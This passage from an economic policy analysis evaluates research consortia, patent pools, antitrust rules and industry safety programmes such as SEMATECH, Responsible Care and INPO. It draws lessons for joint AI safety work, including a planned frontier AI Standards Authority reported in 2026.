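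The climate games also lack a race, since a student who kept her money gained no lead over the others and there was no prize for finishing first. Fernández Domingos and Han's game has a prize but no agreements, and they suggest that future experiments test monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns. One such experiment could use a race in which an accident harms both players, and let a randomly chosen half of the pairs make an agreement before they start. Comparing earnings and accidents between the two halves would measure the added value of the agreement, at least for the players.

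## Studies of research consortia and patent pools among competing firms

Companies choose whether to take part in a joint programme. Economists who study such programmes build a baseline from the companies that stayed out. They have done this mostly for research consortia, in which rival firms pay for research together and share the results.

### Building a baseline from companies that stayed out

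The usual method is difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much the members changed after joining and subtracts how much non-members changed over the same period:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, give figures for SEMATECH, a consortium that American chipmakers founded in 1987. They show average research spending as a percentage of sales:

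| | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 points |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 points |

After SEMATECH was formed, its members' research spending rose by 0.9 percentage points, while non-members' rose by 3.9. By this difference-in-differences estimate, members spent 3.0 points less than they would have if they had followed the non-members' trend. A before-and-after comparison of members alone suggests that SEMATECH raised their spending, and a comparison of the two groups in only the later years suggests that membership made almost no difference.

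The method removes permanent differences between the groups, such as the members' higher spending. But it assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. That is doubtful here, because chip firms founded in the mid-1980s may have done more research than the firms they replaced. Their arrival would raise the non-members' average even if no existing firm changed its budget. When Irwin and Klenow compared each firm with its own past, the estimated fall was smaller, between 1.0 and 1.8 points.

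Selection can bias even that comparison. If an AI company joins the Frontier Model Forum because it is about to double its safety team, its safety record will improve faster than a non-member's even if the Forum achieves nothing. Comparing the company with its own past does not help, because its past record does not reflect the planned expansion.

One remedy is to find something that affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect the result. Irwin and Klenow tried company size, since larger chipmakers had more to gain from joining, but it was of little use.

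The comparison also gives the wrong answer if the programme affects companies outside it. Suppose there are as many outside labs as members, and a programme adds 10 fixes at each member lab and 5 at each outside lab, because outsiders read the published results. Difference-in-differences then gives an estimated gain of 5 fixes per member, but the total gain across all labs is 15 per member. If outsiders instead learn nothing and lose 6 fixes each because members hire their researchers, the estimate is 16 per member, but the total gain is 4.

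Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* found an extreme case of displacement in US data from 1981 to 2004. State tax credits raised research spending within a state, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. A comparison of states with and without credits would count the relocated research twice, because it raises spending in one group and lowers it in the other.

This problem is hard to avoid with only a handful of frontier AI developers. Any non-member similar enough to serve as a comparison probably reads the members' papers and hires from the same pool.

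### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH after Japanese firms had greatly increased their share of the world market. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Department of Defense paid almost half of the roughly $200 million annual budget. More than half of the 400 technical staff at the shared facility in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member companies. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and members could do as much of their own research as they liked.

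Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of what SEMATECH's members gained. According to the "commitment" hypothesis, the consortium got them to spend more on research that also benefits rivals, which each firm would otherwise have left to the others. According to the "sharing" hypothesis, it let them stop repeating one another's work. Commitment should raise members' total research spending by up to 1% of sales, while sharing should lower it. Only the commitment hypothesis gives the government a reason to subsidise the consortium, because firms already have enough incentive to avoid duplicating work.

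Sharing could save members a lot even if most of the joint research was of little use to any one of them. In Irwin and Klenow's model, 14 equal members each contribute a dollar and the government matches it, which funds $28 of research. If a dollar of joint research is worth only 10 cents of a member's own, the $28 replaces $2.80 of the member's own research, and the member saves $1.80 after paying its dollar.

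Irwin and Klenow tested the two hypotheses using accounts from 71 American firms for 1970 to 1993. They controlled for each firm's age, its usual level of research, its spending the year before, and industry-wide conditions in each year. The estimates of 1.0 to 1.8 points include the members' payments to SEMATECH. In 1991, the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. On these estimates, they would have spent about 12% without SEMATECH, or roughly $300 million more, which supports the sharing hypothesis over the commitment hypothesis.

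The sample contains only 6 of the 14 founding members because it is limited to firms whose main business was chips. It includes just 32 annual observations of members after SEMATECH began. Irwin and Klenow also surveyed all 14 companies, and five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not affected their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

A later assessment of the consortium, *SEMATECH Revisited*, calls the estimated effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since a fall of 1.4 points is about 12% of what members would otherwise have spent on research, and the main estimates are between 2.7 and 3.8 times their standard errors. The small number of members in the sample is a better reason for caution.

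### Why lower spending does not settle the question

Some of the members' savings came from the government, which contributed about $100 million a year. Members could have spent less on research even if they had duplicated just as much work as before. The country as a whole therefore saved less than the members did.

It is also unclear whether the members learned as much as they would have on their own. Irwin and Klenow's estimates of the effect of membership on labour productivity growth ranged from −0.4 to 5.8 percentage points a year, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Spending less on research for the same results would be a clear gain, but these estimates are also compatible with members having learned less.

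The profit estimates are a separate reason for doubt. If members had only saved on research, their profits should have risen by about as much as their research spending fell, which is 1 to 2% of sales, but the estimated rise was 5 to 7%. Irwin and Klenow regard this as broadly consistent with sharing, but the gap suggests that members also differed from non-members in some other way in those years, which could have affected their research budgets too.

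SEMATECH's effect on outsiders probably changed over time. At first, companies that developed chipmaking equipment with its help could not sell that equipment to non-members for a year. SEMATECH suspended this rule in late 1991, though members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. Non-members may therefore have lost ground in the early years and benefited later, and a single comparison over the whole period would mix the two effects.

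Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production as a result. That is a gross effect, like the 33 fixes that labs A and B reported, because Intel could not observe what its factories would have achieved without SEMATECH. Three other members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had shifted from developing chipmaking processes to giving grants to equipment makers.

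### Research consortia in Japan

Japan's government organised so many research consortia that economists can compare them with one another. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 that began between 1980 and 1992. With the Japanese Patent Office's help, they identified the types of patent each consortium's goals covered. They then counted how many of those patents the participating firms took out before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those of similar firms that had not taken part.

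Branstetter and Sakakibara's first comparison shows how strong selection can be. In the year a consortium began, participants took out about 63% more patents in its field than the comparison firms, even after allowing for their earlier patenting. Joint research could hardly have produced so large a difference so soon. The gain was only about 5% when the researchers compared each firm with its own record in the same field, which comes closest to difference-in-differences. Most of the apparent benefit therefore probably predated the consortium's work.

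Non-participants also patented more after a consortium started. They may have learned from its results, in which case the 5% figure understates what the consortia achieved. Or the government may have picked fields that were about to grow quickly anyway.

The participants' lead over other firms shrank about six to eight years after the start and then grew again. Half of the consortia ended between their fourth and eighth years. Many participants had to take out patents in the consortium's name, which gave them a reason to hold back good ideas until the project ended. AI companies might similarly withhold flaws if a joint programme required them to share every flaw they found while it lasted. While it ran, the programme would then look less useful than it was, and afterwards the companies would seem to do surprisingly well on their own.

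Some consortia did much better than others. To measure how much members could learn from one another, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared the fields in which they held patents, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix). In their main estimates, a rise of 0.2 was associated with roughly 10% to 24% more patents. This fits economic models in which joint research works best when a lot of knowledge spills over.

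Consortia also did better when their research was more basic. Research managers rated how basic each project was, and consortia rated one standard deviation more basic than average produced about a third more patents, though only 53 consortia had these ratings. Consortia whose members competed directly tended to do worse, but this result disappeared in the strictest comparison and changed sign in the smaller sample.

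The size of a consortium's budget made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its funding. However, they had to assume that each budget was split equally across firms and years, and errors in the resulting estimates could hide an effect of budget size.

If these patterns carry over to AI, developers would gain most from joint research into how models work, and less from joint work on features that help sell a product. Frontier developers build similar systems, so they should have plenty to learn from one another, but they also compete directly. The Japanese results are based on patents, which are outputs rather than outcomes.

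Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that frequent participation in consortia raised a firm's research spending and its productivity, whereas SEMATECH's members cut their research. This may be partly because Japanese firms often ran their own parallel projects when the joint research looked commercially promising. An AI company might likewise spend more on safety after joining a programme if a partner's discovery was worth following up.

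### Competition for the same people

When a programme increases research spending, some of the money may go to raising researchers' pay, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of trained scientists and engineers changes slowly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined this effect for US government research funding and concluded that standard estimates of what such funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

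Suppose a subsidy raises a field's research budget from $100 million to $110 million, and pay in the field rises by 3%. The larger budget buys only about 6.8% more research. An evaluator who assumed 10% more money meant 10% more research would overstate the gain by almost half.

The increase in pay can also displace research at employers that get no subsidy, even if nobody changes jobs. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reported that federal spending between 1968 and 1994, much of it on defence, had raised the pay of aeronautical and electrical engineers but not of mining or civil engineers. Computer makers without federal money then had to pay more for electrical engineers and could afford less research of their own.

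Goolsbee's work applies to AI safety only by analogy, since it did not cover AI or joint programmes. A large joint programme would compete with universities, government testing institutes and smaller companies for the few people who can find dangerous flaws in frontier models. If this competition raised their pay by 10%, a non-profit with a fixed salary budget could afford about 9% fewer of them.

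But AI safety may have a more flexible supply of staff than defence research did. A machine learning engineer can move into safety work much faster than a civil engineer can learn to design aircraft. If the recruits came from teams that make models more capable, the programme might slow those teams down, which some people would count as a benefit. The roughly $10 million that the AI Safety Fund distributed is probably too little to change what researchers earn, but a programme that spent hundreds of millions could. A programme that used only its members' existing safety staff would have little direct effect on pay.

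### When joint research helps rivals raise prices

Companies that meet regularly to discuss research could also use the meetings to avoid competing. IPdigIT's *Is R&D cooperation a steppingstone to collusion?* (2013) explains that this is hard to test because firms have many reasons to join a research venture, and a researcher has to separate the hope of higher prices from the others.

In *Collusion through joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts used market shares to test whether companies that do joint research collude. If joint research only lowers costs, the members sell more and gain market share. If the members collude, they hold back output to raise prices and lose some customers to outsiders. A fall in the members' market share therefore suggests that collusion has outweighed any cost savings. The test needs no data on prices or costs, which companies rarely publish.

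A study of 785 research ventures that American companies registered between 1985 and 1999 found that, on average, joining a venture had no significant effect on market share. Firms gained share when their partners were not competitors, as they would if the research had made them more efficient. When the partners were direct competitors, members tended to lose share, and the loss was clearest for firms with many such links. The danger began when a firm's ventures connected it to about 18% of its direct competitors.

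A firm can reach that level without joining any large venture. In 1999, the oil company Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors through its ventures, but no more than 5 of them in any one venture. An authority that examined each venture separately would have underestimated how well connected Chevron was.

AI developers are more closely connected than that. If we counted ten frontier developers, each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would meet five of its nine competitors there, or 56%. But the 18% figure comes from industries with more firms, and from ventures that mostly aimed to cut production costs. Safety researchers who compare jailbreaks have less reason to talk about prices than participants in those ventures. The market-share test also wouldn't work for a programme that included every major developer, because no outsiders would be left to take the members' customers.

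*Collusion through joint R&D*, by Helland and Goeree, studies how firms responded when the US government strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. The programme spares companies that confess to taking part in a cartel, so the change made collusion riskier without making research less useful. Fewer firms joined research ventures afterwards, which suggests that some had been joining in order to collude.

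Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, tested the idea in a laboratory, where selection is easier to avoid. She put 114 students into 57 pairs of competing sellers. Over 35 rounds, each seller set a price every round and chose every five rounds how much to invest in lowering production costs. In some sessions, the two sellers could sign a binding contract on investment, but no session allowed contracts on prices. In half of the treatments, each seller's investment also lowered the other's costs by the same amount (a full spillover).

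The third column of this table gives the price that Suetens's formula predicts for fully competitive sellers who invest as much as the students did on average.

| | Average price | Price with full competition | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No spillover, no contracts | 94.3 | 83.4 | 10.9 |
| No spillover, contracts allowed | 103.2 | 83.3 | 19.9 |
| Full spillover, no contracts | 93.5 | 82.4 | 11.1 |
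| Full spillover, contracts allowed | 93.5 | 72.2 | 21.3 |

Allowing investment contracts roughly doubled the gap between actual and competitive prices, with or without a spillover. With a full spillover, this change was not visible from prices alone. Contracts led sellers to invest more, which cut their costs by about 14 per unit, but the average price stayed the same, so the sellers kept the whole saving.

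Suetens also found more collusion in rounds with a contract in force than in rounds without one. This comparison is weaker evidence, because pairs who already trusted each other may have been more likely to sign. Each market also had only two sellers, which makes collusion easier than it would be among six AI companies.

Higher prices would not necessarily make AI less safe, and might prevent some accidents if they reduced use. But customers would pay for the programme without knowing it, and that cost reduces its added value.

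### The sewing-machine patent pool

Companies can also cooperate by sharing what they have already invented. In a patent pool, the owners of related patents agree to let one another use them and to license them to outsiders as a package. The first in the United States began in 1856, when Singer, two other sewing-machine makers and the inventor Elias Howe ended years of lawsuits by combining their patents. The pool lasted until 1877.

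In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Lampe and Moser (2010) found that members of a sewing machine patent pool patented less while the pool was active, and that outsiders faced a greater risk of lawsuits. This contradicts the common expectation that pools encourage invention because members no longer need to fear being sued by one another. Fewer patents might have meant only that firms needed less legal protection, so Lampe and Moser also looked at how many stitches a machine could sew per minute. By this measure, machines improved more slowly while the pool was active, and progress picked up again after it ended.

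This evidence comes from a single pool over two decades that included the American Civil War, so other events may have contributed. But Lampe and Moser later studied pools in 20 industries in the 1930s and found that patenting fell after a pool formed, mainly in fields where the pool combined rival solutions to the same problem. Firms had less reason to improve on a competitor's method once they could all use it and shared in the income from it.

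Most joint safety work is less restrictive than a patent pool, because nobody needs a licence to look for jailbreaks and the Forum can't sue a company for inventing a better test. The patent pool findings are more relevant to common standards. If the leading developers all adopted one way of testing for dangerous capabilities, each might put less effort into finding a better one, and a weakness in the shared test would affect them all. To detect these problems, an evaluator would need a measure comparable to stitches per minute for sewing machines, such as the number of dangerous capabilities that outside testers find after a model has passed.

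### What antitrust law allows

American courts treat price fixing between rivals as illegal whatever its effects. They judge most joint research under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 confirmed that this test applies to research ventures. A venture that discloses its members and research plans to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also protected from having to pay treble damages, which are three times the harm it caused.

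*Collusion through joint R&D* notes that the Act covers the testing of basic engineering techniques and the exchange of research information. Joint AI safety research could therefore probably qualify. The Act does not protect rivals that exchange prices, costs or sales figures that the research does not require, so a developer that warns a rival about a jailbreak takes much less legal risk than one that shares its next model's release date.

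In 2000, the FTC and the Department of Justice published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said they would not usually challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, or joint research that at least three independent competitors could match. Collaborations among the leading AI developers would rarely have met the 20% limit. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the guidelines, which they said were out of date. The law did not change, but lawyers lost the document they had relied on to predict what the agencies would accept.

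In a narrower statement from 2014, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This gives companies some reassurance about security, but the statement was about attacks on computer networks, so it applies less clearly to testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition unless they meet four conditions. They must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts joint research between competitors whose combined market share is at most 25%, if all partners have full access to the final results. The exemption does not cover partners that fix prices or limit output. OpenAI, Anthropic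 and Google would probably have a combined share above 25%, so they would have to judge for themselves whether a joint project met the four conditions.

Under EU guidelines, a common standard is unlikely to restrict competition if any competitor can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone has access to the standard on fair terms.

OpenAI's view in September 2026 was that its joint safety work needed no antitrust exemption. That is plausible for model testing and warnings about attacks, which leave each company free to decide what to build and sell. But an agreement to slow down limits what the companies produce, and arguing that the limit makes people safer might not help them in an American court. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low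 bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court replied that antitrust law does not let companies defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

A slowdown agreement could have a large added value and still be illegal, because courts applying the rule of reason weigh its effects on competition, not the number of accidents it avoids. Congress could make such agreements legal by passing an antitrust exemption.

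The FTC's chairman has also warned about safety rules that shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring kept plastic pipes out of a fire safety code that many American states and cities adopted as law. The private association that wrote the code was considering approving plastic pipes, which the steel companies said were a fire hazard. The companies paid for about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and it narrowly failed. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the steel company that had appealed.

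An AI safety standard could exclude competitors without any such scheme. If every new model had to pass tests costing $3 million, OpenAI could easily afford them, but a small developer might never release a model. Its absence would reduce the standard's added value if its models would have been safe, and increase that value if they would have been dangerous.

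## Studies of industry safety programmes and the planned AI standards body

Research consortia mostly exist to help companies make better or cheaper products. Some industries also run joint programmes to prevent accidents and pollution, and these are closer to AI developers' joint safety work. The best studied is Responsible Care, which American chemical companies began in 1989. Economists can compare members' emissions with non-members' because many chemical companies never joined and the US government has collected figures on individual plants' toxic emissions since 1987.

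### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak also hurt other chemical companies, because most of the public did not distinguish between companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to adopt it.

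The programme set out more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each company decided how much and what kind, so it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

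### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and part of the industry. Members tended to be large companies with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than similar companies.

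The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the decline sped up mainly because of companies outside Responsible Care. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the programme look much more successful than it was. After King and Lenox allowed for size and other differences, non-members' emissions fell 10.8 percentage points a year faster from 1990 than before, while members' fell only 1.7 points faster. By difference-in-differences, members improved 9.1 points a year more slowly than they would have if their rate had risen as much as non-members' did.

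The programme could still have had a benefit that this figure doesn't show. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that stayed out. If this pressure made non-members clean up, the programme reduced pollution at the plants used as the baseline. But Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, much of which would probably have happened without the programme (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

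King and Lenox's evidence that membership brought no visible benefit is stronger than their evidence that it did harm. When they compared each company with its own past, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relied on companies that joined or left, and few did after 1990.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a longer record, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and tried harder to remove selection. Irwin and Klenow had tried to do this for SEMATECH using company size, while Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at each owner's other plants, among other things. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. Once Dow joins, its Louisiana plant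 is in the programme too, even though it has faced no local pressure.

A study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so on this estimate membership set plants back by nearly four years. The method assumes that companies don't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. If a member such as Dow used in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, the programme would look better than it was, so this weakness probably doesn't explain the unfavourable result.

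The size of the effect is much less certain than the published figure suggests. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used data on 2,735 plants and put the effect of membership on pollution per employee between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. Neither the draft nor the published version found a meaningful reduction.

In the draft, members' plants looked about 20% more polluting before the correction for selection and 3% to 5% more polluting after it, so most of the gap came from which companies had joined. Selection probably works the other way in the Frontier Model Forum, because companies must meet a safety condition to join.

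### How poor performers gain cover

A company with a bad record gains a lot by displaying the same badge as companies with good records. Economists call it adverse selection when such companies are especially likely to join a programme, and moral hazard when members make less effort because nobody checks. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists both, along with free riding, as the main challenges for industry programmes.

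King and Lenox describe the badge as a "smoke screen". When companies respond to criticism in their own ways, campaigners and regulators can compare the responses and put pressure on the worst companies, but a shared code makes the differences harder to see. A member that has an accident can also argue that it followed accepted practice. With less pressure on them, companies have less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

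A shared safety certificate can hide a developer's poor performance only if outsiders can't measure that performance themselves. Gray Swan's public tracker shows that AI models differ widely in how often they cheat, and anyone could still look up those differences if the developers shared a certificate. Outsiders know much less about how models compare on help with biological weapons, where publishing detailed results could itself be dangerous, so a shared certificate would do more to hide weak developers in that area.

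Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report a draft result that fits this account poorly. Membership raised pollution most at plants that had been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest plants may have improved. They suggest that the dirtier plants responded to pressure from other members or learned from them, and that the cleaner plants used the programme to look green. If that is right, a joint programme can help the companies that are furthest behind and still do harm overall, because the leading companies reduce their efforts.

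### Fewer accidents, but no cleaner air

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants owned by members each year, a reduction of 69%. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

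Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The estimated benefit therefore depends on how many accidents members' plants would have had without the programme. The main estimate implies 4.31 per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members did run larger and more polluting plants, but a gap that large is still hard to believe. The estimated benefit was also significant only at the 10% level.

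A second method matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar measured characteristics. It gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. Even this smaller effect would have saved about $180 million a year. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

A programme may reduce accidents but not pollution because companies have more to gain from preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a company with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and lawsuits. It can also prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by getting managers to focus on safety, and workers have their own reasons to help. Cutting emissions often means buying new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the emissions data, so a company could spend a lot on reducing them without benefiting.

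This fits the economic models of shared security information, in which cooperating firms take account of each other's losses but not those of outsiders. Joint AI safety work may likewise help most with failures that cost developers money. Every developer wants to stop AI agents from deleting customers' files, but has less to gain from preventing a cyberattack on strangers who will never find out which model the attacker used.

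### What outside certification changed

By 2002, the association had started to change the programme. The Duke Chronicle reported the association's response to King and Lenox's findings: a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and a new security programme included outside verification. The association's side also said that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. That recognition was good publicity, but it is not evidence of how much members polluted.

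From 2005, every member had to have accredited outside auditors examine its headquarters and plants, and to renew its certificate every three years. This gave economists a second natural experiment. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared changes in emissions at members' plants and other plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either. Serious accidents are rare, so certification could have prevented a few without producing a detectable effect in the data.

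The most likely explanation is what the auditors checked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that a company had to show that it had a management system and was making progress, but the programme still set no level of emissions for it to meet. An auditor can confirm that a chemical company has a written procedure for reducing leaks without finding out how much the plant leaks.

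### Nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to a fear that another serious accident at any one plant could end the whole industry, much as AI developers worry about one another's accidents.

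INPO sends teams to inspect plants and rates what they find, and the operators' own insurer takes the ratings into account. INPO also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered the plant to shut down.

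Nuclear plants became safer after 1979, but INPO is only one possible reason. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience and improved their equipment. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention the same difficulty in other concentrated industries, where nearly all companies tend to join a programme at once. Rees's history explains how INPO put pressure on badly run plants, but it can't be used to estimate how many accidents this prevented.

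Nuclear operators also had less reason than AI developers to withhold help from each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, while regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator that shared a safety lesson was unlikely to lose customers.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team appears to have an even more impressive record. It brings together airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study accidents and agree on precautions. In the late 1990s, it set out to cut the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 80% within ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but attributes part of the drop to new aircraft and regulations.

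How much the team could have added depends on the trend before it started. If the risk had already been falling by 5% a year, it would have fallen by 40% over the ten years anyway, leaving 43 of the 83 percentage points for everything new, including the team. At 10% a year, only 18 points would be left. Both rates are hypothetical. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one or two in the starting years can make a later fall look much larger.

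One of the team's priorities was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and an FAA rule in 2000 made such equipment compulsory. The team may have persuaded airlines to install it sooner, but the equipment would probably have saved most of the same lives without the team's work.

### Conditions that might explain the difference

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists what effective programmes have in common. Campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, impartial outsiders often check that members comply, and members have a forum where they can revise the rules. Responsible Care started with many meetings but no outside checks. INPO carried out inspections, an insurer took them into account, a regulator could close a plant, and every company in the industry was a member.

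Responsible Care's later history suggests that adding one of these conditions may not be enough. Audits began in 2005, but a company that did badly still risked little more than losing its membership, and the association had never expelled a member. Inspection probably achieves most when somebody can act on the results. King and Lenox similarly suggested that programmes may need "informed outsiders" with the power to punish.

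But this is still a hypothesis. INPO and the aviation team have good reputations, but they are also the two programmes whose members nobody could compare with non-members. Researchers could make that comparison for Responsible Care, and it mostly did badly. Until they did, its supporters could also point to a steep fall in emissions. INPO might look less successful if half the nuclear industry had stayed out and researchers could compare the two groups.

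### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He thought it would need a lot of money, mostly from the industry. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from this proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

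Most of the other details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that talks had started before Amodei's call for coordination in September. The sources also gave the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. By early December 2026, there was no confirmed launch.

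The Authority would have four main jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's report. It would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define what the companies' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice. Defining those commitments could be useful even if the companies make no new ones. If two companies both promise "adequate testing" but mean different things by it, an outsider can't tell whether either has kept its promise.

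The planners disagree about whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some of them think the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lacks the resources to test models thoroughly. More testing could add a lot, but it could also displace testing elsewhere. Possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who already advises CAISI, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Hiring testers from CAISI or METR would reduce their capacity much more than part-time advising, which would take little from either.

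The planners have modelled the AI standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers. A broker that deals with the public generally must belong to FINRA, which can fine it or expel it from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House had told the companies to agree among themselves before the government got involved. They now plan to start without the government, though some still hope for an official role later.

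Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers are still undefined. Without government backing, antitrust law would limit how far competitors could go in punishing one another, and a company that disliked the rules could presumably leave. The planned Authority would therefore have FINRA's structure but lack the legal powers that make brokers comply with FINRA's rules.

Coverage is another weakness. Neither Meta nor xAI backs the plan, and Meta's position was unclear in early December. If both stay out, the Authority will have no power over two companies whose accidents could hurt everyone else. An evaluator could compare members with these two companies, but that would only slightly offset the gap in coverage.

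Some smaller developers have the opposite worry, that they will have to follow rules written by larger rivals. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. A body funded mostly by large companies will find it hard to answer this objection, even if it treats small developers fairly. The conflict is partly unavoidable, because the full coverage that helped INPO would bring in the companies that fear the cost.

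### The White House Accord

The White House Accord has wider membership, since Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it too. It sets out four layers of control over the companies' AI work, including internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, but contains no penalties.

The Accord resembles Responsible Care after 2005 more than it resembles INPO. The chemical industry's experience suggests that audits will change little if they only confirm that a company has a safety process and a committee to supervise it. Auditors could achieve more by testing how the models behave and publishing the results, because customers, insurers and lawmakers could then respond to differences in the results. Even then, audits would not slow the race in Gan's model.

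The White House might one day become the regulator that backs up the industry's own safety work. Jay Clayton, a former US attorney, heads its new Super Intelligence Force and is responsible for planning responses to threats from advanced AI, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. But planning responses is very different from having a regulator's power to shut down a plant.

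| | Who checks | Penalty for falling short | Regulator behind it | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Each company checks itself | Expulsion, never used | None with a role in the programme | Owners of about a third of the plants King and Lenox studied |
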